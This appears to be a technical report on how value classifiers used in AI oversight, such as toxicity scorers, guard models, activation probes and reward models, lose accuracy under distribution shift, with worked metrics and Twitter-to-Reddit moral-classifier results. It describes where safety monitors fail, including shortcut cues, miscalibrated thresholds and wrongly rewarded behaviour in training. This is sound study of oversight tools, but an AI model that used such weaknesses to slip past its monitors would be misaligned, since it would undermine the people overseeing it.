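# How well automated value classifiers used in AI oversight transfer across topics, languages and time

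## What value classifiers are and how AI oversight uses them

A value classifier is a model that assigns a text a label or score for moral content, stance, toxicity or harm. Publishers adopted these classifiers to moderate comment sections, and social scientists adopted them to measure how people argue online. Developers of large language models now use them to screen training text, check users' requests and the model's answers, grade the model in safety tests, or provide the reward that the model is trained to increase. No staff could read all of this text, so developers use a classifier's output in place of a human reader's judgment.

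### The labels and who supplies them

Most datasets of moral content take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of why similar moral themes appear in different cultures. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the theory's five original foundations with their opposites: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. A comment like "You don't walk out on your own family" (an invented example) would get the label loyalty.

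Annotators usually need training before they assign these labels. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) taught 27 undergraduates the theory for two months, then kept the five who showed good agreement and commitment to the project. At least three of the five labelled each of 16,123 Reddit comments, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it. The corpus follows a newer version of the theory that splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and it adds a "thin morality" label for moral judgments that fit none of the foundations. Trager and colleagues say the annotators leaned liberal and came from families richer than the American average.

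Stance means whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target, so a stance label applies to a text and target together. In one comment collected by Allaway and McKeown (2020) in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, the writer asks why customers should have to help out the owners of restaurants and bars. The comment is labelled pro on the topic "living wage" and con on the topic "restaurant owners". Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each pair, and they agreed 75% of the time. They marked very few pairs as neutral, so Allaway and McKeown made most of their neutral examples by matching comments with unrelated topics. A neutral label in this dataset therefore mostly means that the comment is not about the topic.

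Toxicity labels mainly concern the manner of a text. Jigsaw, a Google unit, runs Perspective API, a free online service that scores comments. The service's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. "Only an idiot would write this" would qualify. Harm labels concern what a text asks for or makes possible. Qwen (2025), the language model team at Alibaba, paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" in its training data so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Qwen automated much of the labelling by having several of its own language models vote on the unlabelled examples, with a small set of human labels as the reference.

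The accuracy of a value classifier measures how often it agrees with labels like these, so a classifier with a perfect score on the Reddit corpus would reproduce the majority opinion of five students.

### Five forms of classifier

The smallest general-purpose design is the fine-tuned text encoder. An encoder such as BERT, which Google researchers introduced in the late 2010s, converts a whole text into a list of numbers that captures each word in its context. Developers add a small output layer and train the whole model on labelled examples. The model takes a text, plus the target if the task is stance, and outputs a probability for each label. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Perspective is a classifier of this kind. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that takes in raw bytes instead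 of words from a fixed vocabulary, which helps with misspellings and emoji, and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

A guard model is a safety classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that checks the prompts or responses of another model. *Defensive M2S* (2026) traces these models back to Llama Guard, a 2023 model with six categories of harm. Qwen3Guard, released by Qwen in 2025, takes a set of instructions, a safety policy and the conversation as input. It outputs a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, then the category of harm, and for responses it adds whether the other model refused. A second variant scores the text token by token during generation, so an operator can cut off an answer partway through. Guards have also come to cover more kinds of input. The model in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* classifies content against whatever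 policy the operator supplies, and *TRACE* (2026) lists it among guards that can also judge a model's written reasoning. *UniGuard* (2026) compares guards on records of an AI agent's actions, including tool calls.

An LLM judge is a general language model used as a classifier without special training. Somebody writes a rubric, sends it to the model with the text to be judged, and parses the label or grade that comes back. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set up such a judge at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tried eight alternative prompts and saw no significant improvement. Their judge returned only a decision, with no score that an operator could use to make it stricter or more lenient.

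Reward models take in a prompt and a response and return one number, which is higher for better responses. Developers commonly train them on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the preferred one. The number therefore means little by itself, and developers use it to rank responses or to guide how a training algorithm adjusts a model.

The activation probe is the odd one out, because it never takes in the text. While a language model processes a prompt, each token produces a long list of internal numbers, the model's hidden states, and the probe works on those. In the simplest version, a linear probe, a prompt of n tokens has hidden states x₁ to xₙ at some middle layer, and training finds a list of weights w and a constant b. The score is

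σ( (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The monitored model computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe costs next to nothing. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as judges, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8% of them, on to Flash brought the error below that of either method alone, though the error bars are wide and the main tests cover only cyber misuse.

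### Where oversight uses them

Developers first use classifiers to filter training data, before there is a model to oversee. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that safety classifiers help keep harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual content involving minors, out of the training data. Jigsaw's engineering head Lucy Vasserman warned in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that it is easy to filter too much. Online abuse tends to name the groups it targets, so a filter that removes the abuse also removes a good deal of ordinary text about those groups, and a model trained on what remains may treat a word like "gay" or "Muslim" as toxic in itself.

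Once a model is in service, classifiers check prompts and responses. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs activation classifiers that can interrupt an unsafe answer mid-generation, scans certain conversations in real time, and uses automated systems to look for patterns across conversations. These checks also raise false alarms. The safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models, and OpenAI lets users with harmless requests retry them on a weaker model. Anthropic likewise acknowledged that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5.1 model would still block some benign or borderline uses. Developers can also check the AI system itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the externally deployed model uses tools.

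Grading works the same way, with lower stakes per item. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, gives a model half-sentences likely to prompt toxic text and sends the completions to Perspective for scoring. For GPT-5, OpenAI used language models to grade test conversations in several languages. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, labelled the results automatically, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. OpenAI cautions that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would produce about 10 false alarms per 100,000, more than the entire estimate.

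The remaining use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Qwen used Qwen3Guard this way and reported a much safer model that was still as helpful overall. The GPT-6 Astra card also attributes part of that model's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. Errors seem more worrying here than in the other uses because the model can learn to repeat wrongly rewarded behaviour, whereas a filter's mistake loses a document.

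### How far one classifier can spread

Perspective started in 2017 as a tool to help comment moderators, and its users included the New York Times and Reddit. It was free, took plain text, returned a single number and eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Vasserman told Tech Brew that by 2023 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate the toxicity of their models' output and to reduce harmful training data.

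Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, have now traced its path through research, shortly before Jigsaw closes the service at the end of 2026. They found 241 papers. Eighteen of these criticise the tool itself, and Hartmann and colleagues sorted the other 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 |
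| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |

Of the 223 papers, 140 used Perspective as a measuring instrument, so any errors it made carried into their findings. The total is more reliable than the breakdown by use. One author assigned the categories by hand, mostly from short extracts around each mention of the tool, and a language model run as a cross-check matched 97% of the decisions about which papers to include but only 80% of those about use. The count also excludes companies' unpublished work.

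Hartmann and colleagues worry most about the overlap between the last two rows. Suppose a developer removes every document that Perspective scores as toxic, trains a model on the rest, and then uses Perspective to grade the model. If Perspective wrongly scores some dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect and the model rarely produces it. The model then gets a good grade, and nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake.

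### Counting the errors

Most classifiers return a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which an output counts as positive. Suppose that 1,000 comments include 100 that are truly toxic, and that a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not toxic | 40 | 860 | 900 |

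Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, 80 of 120, or 0.67. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, 40 of 900, or 4.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73.

If raising the threshold to 0.8 means the classifier flags 60 toxic comments and 10 harmless ones, recall falls to 0.60 and the false positive rate to 1.1%, but F1 hardly changes, at 0.71. A moderator would notice the difference immediately, so F1 alone is a poor guide to how a classifier will behave in use. Kramár and colleagues instead set their threshold by weighing missed cases against false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on unrelated traffic.

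AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The first set of counts gives only a range for it. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs. In 80 × 860 = 68,800 of them, the toxic comment was flagged and the harmless one passed, so the order is certainly right. In 20 × 40 = 800, it is certainly wrong. The order of the remaining pairs is unknown, so AUROC must lie between 0.76 and 0.99. A high value means that a good threshold may exist for this set of texts, but it does not show where that threshold is or whether it will be the same for the next set.

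In Qwen's own results, the best setting for its classifier, Qwen3Guard, depends on the benchmark. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Switching between them acts much like moving a threshold. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, the largest version reaches an F1 of 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another safety benchmark, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Qwen's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark, but someone deploying the classifier on new text has no correct labels to show which mode is better. When either mode is used for all seven benchmarks, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival model, PolyGuard.

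This gap between testing and use is common. Jigsaw built Perspective for comments that people write to each other, but researchers later used it to grade machine-written text. Guard models learn partly from prompts written by other models, then have to handle prompts written by the public. In each case, people validate a classifier on one kind of text, and they or, often, others use it on another. This report examines how much of the measured accuracy remains when the topic, platform, language or year changes.

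## How a change of inputs degrades a classifier

Developers usually test a classifier on examples that they set aside from its training data. Those examples come from the same source, so the test measures performance on more of the same. To describe what can change elsewhere, statisticians treat each example as a text x and a label y drawn together from a joint distribution, and they split that distribution into two factors:

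p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is how often each kind of text turns up. The second, p(y|x), is the chance that a given text has the label y. It is close to 0 or 1 for a clear case and in between when careful annotators would disagree. A new topic, platform, language or year can change either factor or both.

### Three types of shift

Researchers long used the same names for different changes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) tried to settle the terms, and its definitions fit value classifiers well. In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, so the texts are unfamiliar but the right label for any particular text stays the same. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same text now deserves a different label. In prevalence shift, which the paper calls prior probability shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y)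 does not. Toxic and harmless comments each look the same as before, but their proportions differ.

Some examples, with invented percentages:

| | Moral content | Stance | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Training on political tweets, use on formal debate arguments | Training on tweets about health-care mergers, use on a merger in entertainment | Training on Wikipedia discussions, use on Twitter |
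| Prevalence shift | Loyalty comments on a fan forum jump from 2% to 20% when a star player joins a rival | Opponents of a law organise, and the share of posts against it rises from 30% to 70% | A third of the training set is toxic, but only 1% of the platform's comments are |
| Concept shift | "Whoever works hardest should earn most" counts as fairness in one dataset, but a second dataset has only a label for equality | The target changes, and a tweet that supported one merger refutes another | A slur is enough for the label "hate" in one dataset but not in another |

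Hate speech datasets define hate differently. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, describes one dataset whose guidelines count the use of a sexist or racist slur as hate, and two others that separate hate speech from offensive language.

The type of shift depends partly on what the designer feeds into the model. For stance detection, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, give the example of a tweet reporting that analysts thought one merger of health insurers probable and another unlikely. The tweet supports the first deal and refutes the second. A change of target is therefore concept shift for a classifier that receives only the tweet, but if the classifier also receives the target, the new pair is a new input and p(y|x) need not change.

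Under covariate shift every text keeps its label, but *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new conditions, points out that the shift still hurts any classifier that falls short of the best possible one. Real classifiers approximate p(y|x) where they had plenty of examples and extrapolate everywhere else. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type for any learning system, because the change happens outside the training data and no method can withstand an arbitrary change in the labelling rule. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve when the inputs and the labelling rule change at once. A move to another language will often change both. But differences between languages are not arbitrary, and people in most places would call a death threat harmful, so some accuracy should carry over.

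### Shortcut learning

Much of the damage from covariate shift comes from shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. In a toy example, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions. It did well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions varied. No test with the original layout could have exposed the problem, because classifying by position gives the same answers there as classifying by shape.

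*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) describes the textual equivalent in a popular dataset of 16,165 tweets, whose creators had searched for words likely to turn up abuse. Many of the tweets discussed whether women should commentate on football, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the four words most strongly associated with abuse, ahead of "sexist". A classifier trained on this dataset was run on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but on inspection at most 5% were abusive. The same kind of classifier had scored an F1 of 80.5 out of 100 within the dataset. Removing 25 topic words from the data lowered that to 74.7, and there were surely other such words. Authorship was another possible shortcut, since two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written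 99% of the racist ones.

The probability that a tweet is abusive given a surface cue such as the word "football", p(y|s), changed, even though the probability given the complete tweet, p(y|x), did not. Nearly every training tweet with that word was abusive, but hardly any tweet with it is abusive on Twitter at large.

Stance classifiers can take a shortcut and ignore the target. Kaushal and colleagues trained one BERT model on tweets about mergers with the target included and another on the tweets alone. On health-care mergers absent from the training data, both averaged an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for human experts. Words like "approves" and "blocks" largely indicated the stance, and only 2% of the tweets had labels for more than one merger. On an entertainment merger, F1 fell to 0.43 for the model given the target and 0.35 for the tweet-only model. Kaushal and colleagues then rebuilt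 the dataset so that the same tweet appeared with several targets and different labels. The tweet-only model, retrained on this version, scored 0.26, close to random guessing. The model given the target scored only 0.51, which is more informative because the design nearly guaranteed that the tweet-only model would do badly.

Some of this is legitimate inference, because a reply can reveal its writer's stance even without the target. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023) found many such replies in discussions of rumours. It also found that leading models given the target performed unexpectedly badly on the remaining posts, which do require it. *Stanceformer* (2024) includes a difficult example, the tweet "Remember, #God has it all worked out." The tone is warm, but the target is atheism, so the correct label is "against". A BERT model trained on tweets labelled it "favour".

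A pattern can correlate with a label in the data without the classifier using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test whether the classifier does use it. A language model proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text, and a statistical filter keeps those that correlate with a label. Another model then edits the pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning, and the change in the classifier's output shows whether the pattern mattered. As a check, they ran the procedure on film reviews, where positive and negative words are legitimate evidence, and it correctly reported no shortcuts. On CivilComments, a large set of online comments, it found ten patterns that the classifiers used, six of which contained words for identities such as religions. The measured effects are upper limits because the edits cannot hold everything else in the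 text fixed.

The BERT classifier in that study classified 92.6% of comments correctly overall but only 59.0% in the worst group, where a group is one identity combined with one label. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained model, had slightly lower worst-group accuracy, at 55.7%. If a new platform had many more comments from the worst group, overall accuracy would fall towards the worst-group accuracy even if the classifier stayed the same. Retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8% and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched the response pairs in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals correlated with the preference labels. They did not test whether any reward model relies on those cues.

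Guard models also react to suspicious vocabulary. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that tries to override a model's instructions. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word (about 2 of 113) and 10.6% of those with three (about 12 of 113), though these counts are small. ShieldGemma flagged none, but that doesn't show it can detect real attacks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) addresses the problem by pairing harmful training examples with harmless ones that have the same topic and alarming vocabulary and differ only in intent. A word like "malware" then appears in both kinds of example, so it can't distinguish them by itself.

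### Broken rankings and misplaced thresholds

A shift can scramble the order in which a classifier ranks texts, or it can preserve the order and move the scores away from the threshold. Suppose a classifier flags comments that score above 0.5, and a moderator checks ten comments on each of three platforms (all the numbers are invented):

| Platform | Scores of toxic comments | Scores of harmless comments | AUROC | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 at any threshold |
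|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.44, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| New, scores halved | 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.22, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.91 |
| New, order scrambled | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.45, 0.25, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

On the platform with halved scores, the classifier flags nothing, but it still separates toxic from harmless comments just as well as before, so lowering the threshold fixes it completely. Something similar happens when a classifier scores everything lower in one language than in another.

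On the platform with the scrambled order, no threshold helps much. The best F1, 0.71, comes from flagging nine of the ten comments. The football shortcut scrambles the order in the same way, because it makes the classifier score harmless tweets about sport higher than real abuse.

Recalibration adjusts a classifier to new data by passing its scores through a new function or moving the threshold. An increasing function keeps the texts in the same order, so AUROC does not change. Recalibration can therefore correct a misplaced threshold, but correcting a poor ranking requires new training data or a different model. Recalibration also requires some labelled examples from the new platform, though far fewer than training does.

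When a classifier's AUROC holds steady but its F1 falls, the threshold may be at fault, or positives may have become rarer, which lowers F1 even if the scores and the threshold are as good as before. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) reports this pattern for a moral classifier on debate arguments.

### Precision when positives are rare

Take N texts, of which a share π are positive. A classifier with recall r catches rπN of them. With a false positive rate f, it also flags f(1 − π)N of the negatives. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives precision, and N cancels:

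precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

With a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the results for 100,000 texts are:

| Share positive | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The classifier is the same in every row, and so is its AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of positives.

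In the six abuse datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared, between 9.6% and 58.1% of the texts were abusive. They cite an estimate of between 0.1% and 3% for Twitter. None of the six datasets was built by pure random sampling, because annotators would have had to read thousands of harmless posts to find a handful of abusive ones. Oversampling abusive posts is a sensible way to spend an annotation budget, but it makes the published precision and F1 poor guides to performance in use.

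A stricter threshold reduces false positives. To keep a precision of 0.95 when 1% of texts are positive, a classifier with a recall of 0.90 needs a false positive rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of the earlier rate. Raising the threshold that far usually lowers recall a lot, so even the best threshold may leave F1 well below its old value.

The scores themselves also change meaning. If only prevalence has shifted, from π to π′, Bayes' rule gives the correction in terms of odds, the probability of a positive divided by the probability of a negative:

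new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against an artificial mix of half toxic and half non-toxic comments. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that mix, the odds would be 9 to 1. Where only 1% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean odds of 9 × 1/99, or a chance of about 8%. Correcting scores this way requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no other new labels. The correction fails if the harmless texts have also changed, as they usually have. On the football tweets, the false positive rate was far higher than expected from the original test.

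### What theory can guarantee

It would be convenient to predict the loss before paying anyone to label new data. The classical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write S for the source domain, where the labelled training data come from, and T for the target domain, where somebody wants to use the classifier h. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

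where ε is the share of texts that h gets wrong. The error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus half a measure of how much the two collections of text differ, plus the combined error on both domains of the best single classifier of the same type.

The proof compares h with that best classifier, h\*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Ben-David and colleagues define d so that the rate at which any two classifiers of this type disagree differs by at most ½d between source and target. On the source, h and h\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

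d is attractive because it requires no labels. One can approximate a distance of this kind by training another classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If that classifier does little better than chance, the domains are close. The exact value is harder to compute because it involves a search over all possible pairs of classifiers, according to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021).

λ, the lowest total error that a single classifier can have across the source and target data, can't be computed without target labels, which are missing. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) says that in practice people assume λ is low. For value classifiers that assumption is doubtful. Suppose two communities write exactly the same texts but label 10% of them in opposite ways. Then d, the difference between the two sets of inputs, is zero, and comparing unlabelled text would not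 reveal the disagreement. Yet any classifier must be wrong about each disputed text in one community or the other, so λ is at least 0.10.

The bound also covers only overall error, which is a poor measure when harmful texts are rare. If 1% of texts are harmful, a monitor that flags nothing has an error of only 1%. The bound's finite-sample version adds an allowance that grows with the model's complexity. For a network the size of BERT, that allowance would normally exceed 1, which makes the guarantee meaningless because error can never exceed 1. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting a classifier's error.

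### What a fair transfer test needs

Measuring how well a classifier transfers requires labelled data from the target, and what the result means depends on the design of the test. The most common omission is a baseline trained on the target data. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) examined more than 14,000 domain shifts and found that a large drop from the source score often just reflects a harder target. In Wiegand and colleagues' figures, a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored an F1 of 88.2 on Wikipedia comments and 62.5 on a set of Facebook posts, an apparent loss of 26 points. But a classifier trained on the Facebook data scored only 70.4 on those posts. The loss from transfer is therefore nearer 8 points, and part of that may be because the Facebook-trained classifier uses shortcuts that work only within the Facebook data.

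The source and target data must also define the label in the same way. Otherwise the test mixes the classifier's mistakes with differences between the two sets of labelling guidelines. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective with human coding of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, where the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Incivility is a different label from toxicity, so that score is weak evidence of how well Perspective detects toxicity in politicians' tweets. Relabelling a few hundred target texts under the source guidelines would separate the classifier's mistakes from the differences in labelling.

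When a classifier is applied to a new language, translated and native test sets measure different things. A translated set keeps the content fixed, so a lower score suggests that the language itself is the cause, provided the translation is good and the labels still apply. But it also keeps the original country's topics and insults. Native text contains local slurs, spelling and politics, and it is what a deployed classifier will receive. A classifier could do well on the translated set and still miss most of the abuse people write in the new language.

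Prevalence in the test set should match prevalence where the classifier will be used. If that would take too much labelling, testers can report recall and the false positive rate separately, and readers can use the formula above to calculate precision for their own setting. Testers must then measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, because harmless texts chosen for a benchmark may be much easier or harder to classify than typical ones.

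Finally, testers should compare a classifier's score with human performance on the same texts. On the merger tweets, a model reached an F1 of 0.72, close to the experts' 0.74. That model was never given the target as input, so a near-human score on one dataset is little evidence of how well a classifier will do on another. Testers should also measure human agreement on the new texts rather than reuse the figure from the source texts. If annotators agree less about sarcastic replies than about news articles, a classifier moved from articles to replies will lose points that retraining can't recover.

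## Moral classifiers on new topics and platforms

Most research on how moral classifiers transfer uses two collections of social media posts. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Hoover and colleagues released in 2020, has about 34,000 distinct tweets in seven subcorpora: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet, choosing among ten categories (a virtue and a vice for each foundation, such as care and harm) or marking it as non-moral.

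The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus covers 12 subreddits on US politics, French politics and everyday life. Later work uses a version with 17,886 comments, somewhat more than its creators reported. The corpus has no separate labels for virtues and vices, so a comment that praises kindness and a comment that condemns cruelty are both labeled care.

The share of each foundation depends heavily on the subject. By majority vote, about 31% of the comments from a forum for relationship advice express care, compared with 1.5% from a forum for nostalgia. Trager and colleagues evaluated BERT separately on each of the three groups of subreddits (the shares below follow from their counts):

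| Reddit comments on | Share labelled care | F1 for care | Share labelled authority | F1 for authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 20% | 0.72 | 2.6% | 0.34 |
| US politics | 12% | 0.54 | 7.6% | 0.51 |
| French politics | 4.5% | 0.43 | 7.1% | 0.20 |

For care, F1 falls as the label gets rarer, as one would expect even from an equally good classifier. But authority is about as common in French politics as in US politics, and its F1 is less than half as high on the French comments, so something other than rarity must make them harder to classify. The French figure is also noisy.

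The shares also depend on how researchers combine the annotators' votes. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a foundation as present if at least one annotator chose it. By that rule, care appears in 40.6% of tweets and 26.5% of Reddit comments, and loyalty appears in 31.1% of tweets and 11.1% of Reddit comments. By majority vote, loyalty appears in about 3% of the same Reddit comments.

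None of these figures is the rate a random sample of Reddit comments would give. Moral comments were so rare on Reddit that Trager and colleagues drew half of each group from the 5% of comments closest in meaning to a list of moral seed words. This sampling probably makes moral vocabulary a better cue inside the corpus than outside it.

### From Twitter to Reddit and back

Cross-topic testing started inside the Twitter corpus. In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (2022), Liscio and colleagues treated its seven topics as separate domains and studied transfer between them. Nguyen and colleagues cite that work to support their warning that classifiers trained on annotated social media posts may not generalise well to new datasets. Transfer between these topics is a fairly mild test, since all seven share a platform, a length limit and a labelling scheme, all of which change in a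 move to Reddit.

Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, tested that move in both directions. They fine-tuned BERT and a smaller version, DistilBERT, on one corpus and tested each model on the whole of the other. The results for BERT, with the F1 of a model trained on the target platform for comparison, were:

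| Label | Reddit to Twitter: recall | F1 | Twitter-trained F1 | Twitter to Reddit: recall | F1 | Reddit-trained F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Non-moral | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

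DistilBERT did about the same, with an F1 of 0.34 for fairness when trained on Reddit and tested on Twitter. The models trained on Reddit lost a substantial part of their accuracy on Twitter, most of all for fairness, and those trained on Twitter detected almost nothing on Reddit.

The overall score doesn't show most of this. Micro-averaged F1, which pools the decisions on all labels, falls from 0.77 to 0.62 when the BERT model trained on Twitter is tested on Reddit. But the model labels nearly every Reddit comment non-moral and is right about 65% of the time, so roughly 65% of the comments must be non-moral. A program that always answered "non-moral" would get an F1 of about 0.79 on that label, the same as BERT. It would also get the complete set of labels right for about 65% of comments, compared with 64% for BERT.

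### Why the two directions differ

Naranbat and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the platforms. Tweets are short and their moral cues are specific, so a model trained on them learns cues that seldom appear in longer, more varied discussions. A model trained on Reddit is exposed to more ways of expressing the same concern. This explanation is plausible, as the average Reddit comment is about twice as long as the average tweet, but the researchers' handling of the labels may matter more.

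The researchers kept only labels with the same name in both corpora. By their description, this excluded tweets labelled harm, cheating, betrayal or subversion, while the Reddit labels still covered both vices and virtues. For example, the invented comment "He hit her and everyone just watched" would be labelled care in the Reddit corpus but harm in the Twitter corpus, so the Twitter model would never have trained on anything like it. As one would expect, the Twitter model missed most of the care on Reddit but was usually right about the little it flagged, with a recall of 0.04 and a precision of 0.77. The reverse test was much easier because the Reddit model had trained on both virtues and vices and was tested only on virtues. Much of the collapse therefore looks like concept shift, in the sense used in the previous section, caused by how the researchers matched the labels.

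Trager and colleagues' tests on the same two corpora, also with BERT, support this reading:

| F1 | Reddit to Twitter: Naranbat and colleagues | Reddit to Twitter: Trager and colleagues | Twitter to Reddit: Naranbat and colleagues | Twitter to Reddit: Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Fairness | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
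| Authority | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The two studies report similar results for transfer from Reddit to Twitter but very different results for transfer from Twitter to Reddit, where Trager and colleagues found a recall of 0.35 for care and 0.44 for authority. If the platforms themselves explained that result, both studies should have found it.

Training also differed, as Trager and colleagues gave rare labels more weight in the loss function, which raises the scores for those labels and has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Naranbat and colleagues deliberately did no balancing. The lack of balancing can't be the whole explanation, because their Twitter model still had a recall of 0.54 for care on Twitter itself.

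Measured against models trained on the target platform, Trager and colleagues' results even reverse the asymmetry. On Twitter, the Reddit model trails the Twitter model by 22 points of F1 for care, 27 for authority and 47 for fairness. On Reddit, the Twitter model trails by 19 points for care and 9 for authority. (Fairness on Reddit has no direct equivalent, because that corpus splits the label in two.)

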